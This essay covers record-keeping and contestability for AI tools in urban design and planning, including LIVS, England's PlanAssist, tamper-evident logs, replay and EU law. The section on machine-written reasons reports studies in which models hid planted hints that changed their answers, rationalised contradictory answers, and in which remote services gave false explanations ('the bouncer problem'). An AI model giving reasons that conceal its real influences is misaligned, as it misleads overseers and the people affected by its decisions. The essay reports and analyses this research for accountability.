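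Data attribution methods try to estimate those contributions. The usual definition is counterfactual: the influence of a picture z is the difference between what the model does after training on the full dataset D and what it would have done without z. The "what it does" has to be a number, f, such as the share of generated streets that contain parked cars. Retraining the model once for every picture would be absurdly expensive, so researchers approximate. One well-known method, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics into machine learning in 2017, uses the influence function:

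f(D) − f(D without z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here n is the number of pictures, θ the trained weights, and L(z, θ) the model's error on picture z. Each ∇ shows how a quantity changes as the weights change slightly, and H describes the curvature of the average error around θ. The formula estimates how far removing z would shift the weights, and how much that shift would change f. It works well for simple models that have settled on a single best set of weights. Large image generators haven't, and for them the estimate can differ a lot from the result of real retraining. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested attribution on diffusion models in 2023 and found that some choices with no theoretical justification worked better than the ones theory recommended. The methods are therefore usable as tools, but if a resident presented one of their scores at a hearing, an opponent could easily attack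 it.

Occasionally the evidence is much stronger. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took captions from 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. They found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. When a generated façade matches a photograph in the training set almost exactly, copying is the obvious explanation. But most generated images slightly resemble thousands of training pictures, and resemblance alone does not show that any of them influenced the result.

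Even with better mathematics, measuring the influence of one picture at a time can miss the influence of a group. Suppose 10,000 training pictures show cars parked at the kerb, and 80% of the generated streets have parked cars. If the developer removes one of those pictures and retrains, the figure stays at 80%. If it removes all 10,000, the figure might fall to 10%. Each picture has almost no influence, yet together they account for 70 percentage points. A resident would do better to ask about a group, such as all the pictures from property-listings sites. The developer can only answer that question if it recorded where each picture came from, so attribution needs good provenance records and can't replace them.

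Attribution could at best show that the property listings made the model more likely to draw parked cars, not whether the developer was justified in using them or what the model would have drawn if it had learned from pictures that nobody collected. Most methods also require the training data and the weights, which the vendor holds. The most convincing test for a block of data is simpler, and compares a model trained with the data to one trained without it. When a company tunes a base model on local data, the untuned model already serves as the one trained without that data.

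### Local data on a borrowed model: LIVS

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in Montréal spent two years building a dataset of residents' preferences, which they used to tune an image generator. They contacted 100 community organisations, including disability groups, neighbourhood councils and youth networks, and worked with 30. Residents looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts. Together they merged these into 35 criteria and then, after ranking them, into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

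Residents, architects and computer scientists then wrote 440 prompts, and a language model added about 2,900 more. The team gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator from Stability AI, and kept 13,462 images for rating. Eighteen people compared images in pairs on three of the six criteria at a time, because judging all six had proved tiring in a trial. After cleaning, the dataset had 37,710 comparisons.

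The team tuned SDXL on most of these with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred image in each pair and less likely to produce the other. The method needs one winner per pair, so if a resident preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won by two to one. The team left out neutral answers because they were no use for training. The dataset therefore contains disagreements that the model did not learn, and a resident who wants to argue that inclusivity lost out would need the original ratings.

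At a later workshop, 25 residents made the 2,100 judgements mentioned earlier. They chose the tuned model in 700, chose the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. (The 2025 paper gives a total of 2,200, but its three counts add up to 2,100, the total in Mushkani's later work.) When residents had a preference, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time. Mushkani puts the margin of error at about three points either way, but he treats every judgement as independent. Each resident made 84 on average, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

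The improvement was greatest for comfort and invitingness, which also had the most ratings. Residents gave fewer neutral answers when a person had written the prompt, which fits the suspicion that some neutral votes meant only that two images looked alike. Two participants who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference for either model. That is too few people to draw a conclusion from, but the tuned images may appeal most to those who helped define the criteria. A test with residents from outside the project would help to answer that.

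LIVS is a far better record than anything a large vendor publishes. A resident can read how the participants defined accessibility, see how many people rated the images, and argue that the team should not have merged her concern into a broader one. She cannot do the same for the base model, SDXL. Stability AI's 2023 technical report describes its training data as "an internal dataset" and does not name the sources.

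The base model, SDXL, generated every image the residents rated, which also limited the preferences they could express. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving (textured paving that blind people can feel underfoot) or signs in several languages, although the residents' definitions of accessibility and inclusivity had covered all three. This is probably because SDXL seldom drew these features well, so few pairs gave residents a chance to choose them. The team did not test this explanation, but counting the ramps in the 13,462 images would be a reasonable start.

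Prompts about safety could also produce images with police or security guards, which Mushkani notes would change the meaning of safety for groups that the police treat differently. The participants' definition of safety includes lighting, visibility and barriers, but not police. The association may come from SDXL's original training data, though no outsider can check. Good local data made the generator's images somewhat more appealing to the people who supplied it, and gave them a record they could challenge. But it could not reliably correct what the base model drew badly, or show where the base model's associations came from.

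### What appears in no list

Even a complete list of sources leaves out ramps that nobody photographed. Finding such a gap requires comparing the dataset with something outside it. Suppose a borough has 4,000 street corners and its scoring model was trained on photographs of 3,100 of them. Only a comparison with the borough's own map would show that 700 of the 900 missing corners are in two districts where the camera car couldn't get through.

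The way data is collected often determines what is missing. Orr cites research showing that web crawlers, the programs that gather pages for training, can favour institutional sites that are older, well connected and in English. If a community centre posts photographs of its new entrance ramp on a page that nobody links to, they may never reach the dataset. Filters remove more material. A developer that keeps only attractive pictures may discard most photographs of broken pavements, and a summary might describe this as "quality filtering".

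Street Review, the other Montréal project, scores streets from images, but Mushkani acknowledges that images do not consistently show experiences such as harassment and policing. Even a perfect collection of photographs would miss some of these experiences, so somebody has to ask the people who use the streets.

A dataset's makers can record some of what is missing if they keep track of where they sought data and didn't get it. LIVS gives the number of organisations contacted as well as the number that took part, so a reader knows that 70 did not. A list of those 70 would be even more useful, because a reader could check whether, say, most of the groups for older people were among them. Developers can easily document filters too, by logging how many pictures each one removed and keeping a random sample for inspection. These records don't cover gaps that nobody on the team suspected, and a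 resident may know more about those than the developer. The wheelchair user in Montréal, for example, can tell that the model missed her kerb without seeing the training data.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers object that even a partial list would help their rivals. In its lawsuit, xAI says the California law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The objection has some merit, because choosing and cleaning data takes skill and money, and a competitor who learned which archives were worth licensing could skip much of the search. Developers also have a less sympathetic reason for secrecy, since a detailed list would help copyright holders sue them. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion.

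California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The judge who refused to block the law also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may reward openness more than the public does. But a description general enough to be harmless to xAI is also of little use to someone disputing a design.

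One way around this is to give accredited auditors access to the data. The auditors are bound to secrecy but publish answers to particular questions. A residents' group might ask what share of the street pictures shows a step-free entrance, and be told "about 2%" without learning who supplied the pictures. The Transparency Index already has an item on whether any third party has direct access to the training data. For this to work, somebody has to accredit and pay the auditors, the developer has to be obliged to let them in, and the residents have to accept a figure they can't check. It would help if the residents could choose the question, because an auditor who looks only for copyright problems won't count step-free entrances.

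Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing training data than commercial secrecy, because the people it protects did not build the model. Street photographs show faces, number plates and front doors, and a developer that published its whole dataset would expose them again. But secrecy can also hide harmful material. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public index of web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit behind it, took the index offline. In a closed dataset, the same images could have gone unnoticed by anyone outside the company. A search tool that lets people look for their own pictures, or an auditor who scans the files, could find such material without the developer publishing everything.

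Small local datasets have almost the opposite problem. LIVS had eighteen raters, and the team shares their self-described characteristics with researchers, with the raters' consent. In a group that small, a person's age, disability and ethnicity together may identify them. The common remedy is to publish only totals and suppress any group with fewer than, say, five members. But if three of the eighteen use wheelchairs, readers then can't see how their ratings differed from everyone else's. An auditor with access to the individual ratings could report that wheelchair users disagreed with the majority about ramps, without publishing any one person's ratings.

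## Logging decisions: machine-written reasons, reruns and tampering

Good records of training data can help explain why a system tends to favour some designs over others. Someone who disputes a single decision also needs to know how that decision was made. Suppose a homeowner asks a council for permission for a loft conversion with a large window in the back of the roof. A neighbour writes that the window would look straight into her bathroom. The council approves the plan, and the neighbour wants to know whether her letter made any difference.

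### What to record at each stage

When English courts review an official decision, they usually ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant, got the facts right and avoided even the appearance of bias. They often don't decide whether the result was right. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend this approach to algorithms in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They call a system reviewable if its owner keeps the records needed to ask such questions. Their framework includes systems that only advise a person, so it would cover the loft conversion even if an officer made the final decision.

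They divide the life of a system into four stages, and suggest records for each.

| Stage | Steps | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, buying | Why the organisation wants the system and what it replaces; risk assessments and what changed because of them; contracts and acceptance tests |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the data came from; how the team cleaned and labelled it; methods tried and dropped; how the team defined success, and the test results |
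| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training and procedures; the inputs, outputs, time and software version for each decision; what the user saw and did; what happened next |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system, why, and what they found; what the organisation released, to whom and when |

The neighbour mainly needs the third row. For this stage, Cobbe and colleagues want a record of what happens in practice, because it often differs from the written procedure. A manual might require the officer to read every objection in full. If she is busy and reads only the software's summary, a log of the documents she opened would show that, whereas someone relying on the manual would think she had read every objection.

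Earlier records affect whether anyone can obtain the later ones. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rent subsidies, because another company owned the system and intellectual property law protected it. They therefore recommend arrangements that let a buyer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A council has to negotiate these arrangements before it signs the contract, when it has no particular objector in mind.

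Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything, because storage would be expensive, reviewers would have too much to sift through, and the log would contain a lot of personal information that could leak or attract police interest. They want each record to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to receive it.

However, somebody has to decide in advance what is relevant. Cobbe and colleagues themselves describe "unwitting opacity", where staff don't record something because they don't realise it matters. For example, a developer might never think to log whether the software analysed the side of the neighbour's house or only a map, but the neighbour might care. Asking a few past objectors what they had wanted to know would be an easy way to reduce this problem, though it would not remove it.

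### PlanAssist and its audit trail

England is now testing software called PlanAssist, formerly Augmented Planning Decisions, on this kind of application. The housing ministry and the government's AI unit developed it with Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British company Faculty. The ministry is paying £8.2 million for it, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). The government sought bids in November 2025, awarded the contract in February 2026 and began trials in Barnet, Camden and Dorset in May, according to its project page *Building better planning*.

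PlanAssist handles "householder" applications, such as extensions and loft conversions, which make up nearly 70% of planning applications in England. It first checks that the documents are complete. It then looks for constraints such as listed buildings and protected trees, compares the proposal with national and local policies, and summarises neighbours' comments and earlier decisions about the property (Blake, 2026, *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*). *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), Faculty's account of the project, says the tool recommends that the officer approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The tool also drafts the officer's report, including the reasons. That draft could matter in court, because a judge can quash a permission if the report was seriously misleading.

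The officer makes the decision and can edit or overrule anything the tool produces. The ministry (MHCLG) also promises, in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), that the officer will still balance the competing considerations. But the tool does some of the work before that. If its summary reduces the neighbour's letter to "concerns about privacy", an officer who reads only the summary won't know about the bathroom.

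PlanAssist cut the time taken to assess householder applications by up to 58%, which is DeepMind's main result in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). That is the best result, so the average saving may be much smaller. Homeowners mostly care about the total wait, which the government wants to cut from eight weeks to four. Faster assessment can't shorten the three weeks that neighbours normally get to comment. The figure also doesn't measure whether the recommendations were right.

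The government had planned to extend the trials to nine or ten more councils if the results were good. By November it was expanding the tool to 12 more, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026). A London Assembly committee is still investigating AI in planning, according to the Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026).

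DeepMind has confirmed that the tool keeps an audit trail. Larter and Thacker (2026) write in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* that the prototype records its work at every step, creating "a robust audit trail for every decision to support the planning officer". Maltby and Leow add that officers can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it. The original procurement notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts site, called for "reasoned, verifiable recommendations". The June press release does not mention an audit trail, so the confirmation comes from the developer rather than the ministry.

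Whether residents can see this log is much less clear. Neither DeepMind nor Faculty mentioned access for residents when they announced the tool in June. In the part of its June post addressed to residents, the MHCLG team promised faster, more consistent decisions and more time for officers to talk to people, but did not mention the log.

The neighbour can already see part of the file. Camden's planning register includes the application form, supporting reports and comments from the public, according to Camden Council's *LBC Planning Privacy Notice* (2025), which predates the trial. The ministry is consulting until 30 December on a national standard for planning data. Under the proposal in MHCLG's *Data-driven development management* (2026), the standard would cover information recorded when someone submits an application and when the council decides it, but PlanAssist is used between those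 two points.

The government guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* also provides for public records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions. Such a record would document the tool rather than log each use, so the neighbour would still have to ask the council how the tool had summarised her letter.

### Why people stop writing down their reasons

Software that writes down the reasons for its decisions could solve an old problem in design. Researchers have been trying to get designers to record their reasons since 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), a format for writing down the issues, positions and arguments in a planning debate. For the loft, the issue might be how to keep the bathroom private, and the positions might be frosted glass or a smaller window. An argument against frosted glass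 would be that the new bedroom loses its view.

Keeping these records can save more than it costs. In the late 1980s, a software team at the computer company NCR recorded its design debates in a simple text version of IBIS. People found 11 design errors when they later transferred these notes to a specialised program. Jeff Conklin and KC Burgess-Yakemovic reported in 1991 that finding the errors early had saved an estimated three to six times the cost of keeping the record. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Conklin had helped develop the specialised program and the saving is an estimate of what the errors would otherwise have cost.

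People who took no part in the design get less from such a record. In 1996 Laurent Karsenty gave professional designers the recorded reasons for a project they had not worked on and asked them to understand and assess it. The record contained answers to only about 41% of their questions. A neighbour with no design training might well do worse, and her questions would probably differ more from those its writers had expected.

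Much of a full record also goes unused. In two experiments in 2013, Davide Falessi and colleagues gave 75 master's students software tasks and tracked which parts of the design record they needed. Keeping only the kinds of information that students needed at least half the time would have cut the record by about half. Which half was useful depended on the task. This supports the selective approach of Cobbe and colleagues when an organisation can predict what people will use the record for, but that is harder to predict when people object to a decision.

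Designers who don't record their reasons usually blame a lack of time or money, as Antony Tang and colleagues found in a 2006 survey of 81 software architects. In a 1988 study of why software for groups often fails, Jonathan Grudin described a deeper cause: one person does the extra work and another benefits. An architect who spends an hour recording why she rejected a smaller window may help a neighbour two years later, but she still has to finish today's drawings. If the neighbour might use the record against her in court, she has another reason to keep it short.

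A language model can draft several pages of reasons in a minute, but checking them still takes time. If an officer needs twenty minutes to check a draft properly and has thirty applications on her desk, she may approve it after a glance. The well-written reasons on file would then be very little evidence of what she thought.

Keeping both the tool's draft and the final report would help, because the differences show where the officer intervened. Software can store both without extra work from her. If she changed nothing in 200 reports, the drafts may have been very good, or she may not have read them. Recording how long she spent on each draft would help distinguish these explanations, although few officers would like being timed.

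### Whether machine-written reasons are true

A draft can quote the right policy accurately and still leave out what led to the recommendation. Suppose the homeowner's application mentions that an officer has informally called the window acceptable. That remark might be why the tool recommends approval, even though its written reasons cover only the council's policy on roof windows.

Researchers have tested for this kind of omission by planting an influence themselves. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so an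 officer could be wrong to trust a long explanation more than a short one.

Richard Young ran a similar test on twelve models with downloadable weights in 2026. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40% of cases for the worst model and 90% for the best. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 88% of the working that models produce before they answer, but in only about 29% of the answers themselves. A planning tool that saves only the finished report could therefore lose most of the evidence of such influences. Larter and Thacker promise a "clear chain of thought", but don't specify whether that means the model's raw working or a tidied account of it.

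These percentages depend on how the researchers count. In a second 2026 paper, Young used three automatic methods to judge the same reasoning, and the share that acknowledged the hint was 70%, 74% or 83%, depending on the method. One method may count a brief mention of the hint, while another counts only statements that the model relied on it. The models' rankings also changed with the method, so a council shouldn't choose between two products because of a small difference in such a score.

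Models can also invent reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models answer yes when asked whether one thing is larger than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give arguments for both answers. They found such patterns in 13% of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A council could easily adapt the test by asking the tool whether the window complies with the privacy policy, asking in a separate session whether it breaches the policy, and checking whether both answers are yes.

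None of these experiments studied planning reports, so their rates may not apply to them. Like the homeowner's remark about the officer, the hints were easy to use without working through any steps. When an influence requires several steps of reasoning, a model usually has to write some of them down, and Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the influence is then hard for models to hide. A log may therefore be fairly reliable about how the tool calculated the distance between two windows, but much less reliable about why it treated 18 metres as enough.

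For some challenges, it doesn't matter whether the stated reasons are the real ones. If the report relies on a policy that the council withdrew last year, the neighbour can show that the reason is bad whatever role it played in the model. The officer who signed the report has adopted that reason and has to defend it. The real causes matter more when each report looks reasonable but the results show a pattern. For example, the tool might favour applications written by professional agents, who know which phrases to use. Each applicant would receive a plausible reason about windows or roofs, and no single report would mention the preference for agents' phrasing.

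### The bouncer problem

Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan described this difficulty in a 2020 paper on explanations from remote services. In their example, a nightclub bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that they have the wrong shoes. Someone who hears this once, on her own, can't tell whether it is true, because her shoes and his refusal both fit his story.

The same thing can happen when a person sends her details to an algorithm over a network and receives a decision and an explanation, but has no access to the model. The service can apply its real rule, then look for a simpler rule that gives her the same result without using anything embarrassing, and present that as the explanation. It can invent a different rule for the next person. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single explanation can't rule this out, because it is consistent with the decision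 she received.

Two people can sometimes catch a bouncer in a lie by comparing how he treated them. If he says he refused one for her shoes but admits another in the same shoes, then the shoes can't be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan built a working version of this attack, in which a system gives false explanations for its decisions, and calculated how likely a user would be to find such a contradiction by collecting several explanations. The chance was low in practical settings because two cases rarely share the exact features needed to reveal the lie.

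Planning has an advantage over the nightclub because councils publish many applications and decisions. The neighbour, whose bathroom is 18 metres from a loft window the council approved, could look for one it refused for overlooking a bathroom 20 metres away. The council would probably answer that the sites differ, perhaps because one has a tall hedge. A residents' group with a hundred such pairs would have a stronger argument. An auditor with direct access to the tool could do better still by changing a single detail of an application and running the tool again.

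### Running the system again

Replay means rerunning a system from its record, so the record must include everything that could affect the output. For a tool built on a language model, that includes the exact model version, the instructions given to it, the random seed, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words. It also includes every document the tool retrieved, in the order the model received them. If the council revised its local plan in June, a rerun in September that searches the current website may cite a policy that didn't exist when the officer decided.

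The result of a rerun also depends on the software libraries and hardware. The developers of PyTorch, a library that many image generators use, warn that results may differ between releases or platforms, even with the same seed. An optimiser that stops after a fixed time can also give different results on different machines. In ten minutes, a faster computer may examine 8,000 layouts where an older one examined 5,000, and find a better layout. Stopping the search after a fixed number of layouts avoids this problem.

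Hosted models, which run on a vendor's computers, are harder to replay. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times. They set the model to always pick the most probable next word, which removes deliberate randomness, but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

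The cause lies in how computers round numbers. A simple example is:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On paper both sums equal 0.1. In the first, the computer can't store such a large number precisely enough to keep the 0.1, so it is lost. A language model adds many numbers, and the server running it changes the order of some additions depending on how many requests it is processing at once. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. The neighbour's result could therefore differ slightly because of how many requests other customers were making at the time.

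He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix increased the time for a test batch from 26 seconds to 42. Exact replay is therefore possible for an organisation that runs its own model and accepts the slower speed. A council that rents a model has to rely on the vendor to offer exact replay and keep the old version available. If the vendor has retired that version, a rerun on its successor is evidence about a different system.

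Even without exact replay, repeated runs can help show whether the neighbour's letter mattered. Suppose an auditor runs the application 50 times with the letter in the file and 50 times without it. If the tool recommends refusal in 34 runs with the letter and 12 without, the letter clearly influences the recommendation, even if the written reasons don't mention it. If the count is 12 in both sets, the letter probably made little difference to the tool, though the officer may still have considered it. For this test to work, the audit trail has to contain the original files, not just the tool's summary of the letter.

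### Tamper-evident logs

All this assumes that nobody has changed the log since the system wrote it, but an official who fears a challenge could edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

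In a hash chain, each new fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, H is the hash function and the bar means "followed by", then:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ | e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ | e₃)

The table applies this to the loft conversion, with invented four-character fingerprints to keep it readable.

| | Entry | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
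| 1 | 3 March, 10:02. Tool recommends refusal: window overlooks number 14 | Entry 1 | 5d1a |
| 2 | 3 March, 10:40. Officer changes this to approval with frosted glass | 5d1a and entry 2 | b07e |
| 3 | 4 March, 09:15. Council issues the approval | b07e and entry 3 | 91c4 |

Suppose someone later deletes "with frosted glass" from entry 2. Anyone who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets, say, 2f63 instead of b07e. The first fingerprint still matches and the second doesn't, so the alteration must be in entry 2. If the forger replaces b07e with 2f63 to hide the change, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because the system calculated it from b07e.

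The forger could also recalculate the third fingerprint, which would make the altered log consistent, but the log would no longer end in 91c4. The neighbour can detect the forgery if the council printed 91c4 on her decision letter. She could tell from that fingerprint alone that the log had changed, but she would need the earlier ones to find where. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody outside the council's control holds a recent fingerprint. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamps of this kind in 1991, and their company later published fingerprints in the *New York Times*, where nobody could quietly change them.

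A chain with millions of entries would be slow to check from the beginning, so larger logs often arrange the fingerprints in a tree. They combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains at the top. A tree of about a million entries has 20 levels, so the neighbour could confirm that her entry is in the log using 20 other fingerprints, without seeing anyone else's file.

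The chain proves only that an entry's text hasn't changed since someone added it, not that the entry is true. If the officer logs a site visit she never made, the chain will preserve the false entry like any other. A photograph taken at the site would be better evidence of the visit, or a door-entry record if the visit was indoors.

The chain also can't reveal that a run was never logged. An officer could run the tool five times, get four recommendations to refuse and one to approve, and log only the last. The chain would contain one run and pass every check. The software could make this harder by numbering each run and logging it automatically before showing the result. An auditor could also compare the log with the vendor's bill and ask the council to explain any difference, such as 500 runs paid for in March but only 430 logged.

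Permanent logs also raise a privacy problem, because the council may later have to delete the neighbour's letter. The usual solution is to keep the letter in a separate file and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The council can then delete the file without breaking the chain, but afterwards nobody can check what the letter contained.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An organisation can also use a fingerprint to commit to a choice before revealing it. Before starting the search, the housing association from earlier could publish the fingerprint of its optimiser's weight on the number of homes, 0.45, combined with a long random number. After the search it would reveal both numbers, and residents could recalculate the fingerprint. If it matched, they would know that nobody had changed the weight after seeing which layout won.

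The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the weight has two decimal places, there are only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00, and a resident could calculate the fingerprint of every one in an instant. A long random number would give her too many combinations to try. The procedure takes little effort and would work for any setting in the optimiser's record. It wouldn't stop the association from running a secret search and then committing to its favourite weight.

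Commitments are more powerful when combined with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using the two together for public decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). In the loft case, the vendor would first publish a commitment to its model. With each recommendation, it would provide a proof that the committed model produces that result for that application. The neighbour could check the proof on her own computer, while the vendor kept the model secret.

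This would stop the vendor from applying one model to her street and another to a richer one, because every proof would refer to the same commitment. The vendor could also prove particular facts about the model, for instance that its recommendation would have been the same had the application come from a different postcode. But the proof would confirm only that the committed model had written the stated reasons, not that they were the real ones.

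Such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to a resident. Fifteen minutes might be acceptable for a decision that takes eight weeks, but a tool like PlanAssist may call a much larger model dozens of times for one application. Using a processor that signs a statement of which software it ran needs less computation, but residents then have to trust the company that made the processor.

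Kroll and colleagues' method also covers only what happens after the data enters the system. If the council scanned only the first page of the neighbour's letter, and she described the bathroom on the second, the vendor could still supply a valid proof for a recommendation that never took the bathroom into account.

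## Who must keep these records and who may see them

A complete log of the loft decision helps the neighbour only if she can see it. Many rules now require organisations to keep records of their AI systems, but most rely on managers or regulators to read them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, call such a requirement an agency duty, because it binds an institution and works through that institution's chain of command. An affected-person right is one the neighbour could invoke herself.

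The wording of a rule doesn't always show whether the people it affects can enforce it. North Carolina's policy on AI in state agencies says an agency "shall provide notice" to people its use of AI may affect, but it also says that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the state. If an agency fails to give notice, its managers can object, but the person who should have been notified can't enforce the policy.

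Some laws let a person ask for an explanation or a review, but allow only a public official to take the organisation to court if it refuses.

### The EU AI Act and the tools it leaves out

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The documentation covers the training data, the tests and the main design choices, including what the system optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. The system must also log events automatically, and the organisations that control the logs must keep them for at least six months. That minimum is short for a design decision. If a borough chose in March which pavements to rebuild and began work the following spring, the log might no longer exist.

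All of these duties fall on agencies. Regulators can demand the documentation and the logs, but residents can't. A person has a right to an explanation if an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects her and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She can also complain to the regulator, but she needs another law to get the decision changed.

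A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Architecture and town planning are not on the list, so the high-risk rules normally do not cover an optimiser that arranges blocks of flats or an image generator that draws streets for a consultation.

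The nearest entry covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tools that merely support, inform, organise or optimise such infrastructure. Their examples classify software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow. A council could use that analysis to justify permanently closing a street to cars, which may affect residents far more than a change in signal timing. The Act also excludes critical infrastructure from the right to an explanation, so nobody would have that right even for the traffic-light software.

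*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) narrowed the category further in July 2026 by specifying that a system meant only for performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience has no safety function. Its preamble gives tools that score applications for public permits as an example of "other AI systems" whose biases could shut some groups out of public services. The regulation lets the makers and users of these tools process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. This might help a council find a fault in its permit software, but it gives applicants no right they could invoke.

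The high-risk rules have also been delayed, until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The right to an explanation applies only to systems on the list, so it will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

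There is a fair case for exempting design tools from record-keeping duties. Many architects write their own scripts, and a ten-person practice would struggle to document each one as thoroughly as a company that sells hiring software. Planning law already lets residents comment on many proposals, but it generally doesn't require anyone to keep an optimiser's weights or its rejected layouts, so residents may have to comment without them.

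### Data protection and decisions about one person

European data protection law gives people rights they can enforce in court themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person affected can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

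The EU's Court of Justice explained what people are entitled to learn about automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a step-by-step description too complicated to follow would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might help.

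The credit company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law can't rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret. The same procedure would suit a dispute about design software, since a judge could read an optimiser's settings without publishing them.

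A street layout rarely qualifies for any of this. The software usually works with kerb heights, traffic counts and photographs of pavements rather than data about a particular resident, and its decisions concern the street, not an individual. A council or an official also normally approves the plan, so the software does not decide alone.

A decision can count as automated even when a person signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An official who approves every layout the software recommends might not count as the decision-maker. But the wheelchair user in Montréal would still have the other problem, because the model scored her street and held no file on her.

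Some design software makes decisions about individuals. A school district's optimiser might use pupils' home addresses to assign each pupil to a bus stop. If it assigned a child to a stop across a dangerous road and nobody checked the assignment, her parents would have a much better claim under the GDPR than if they objected to the timetable as a whole. They would still have to show that the assignment affected her significantly enough.

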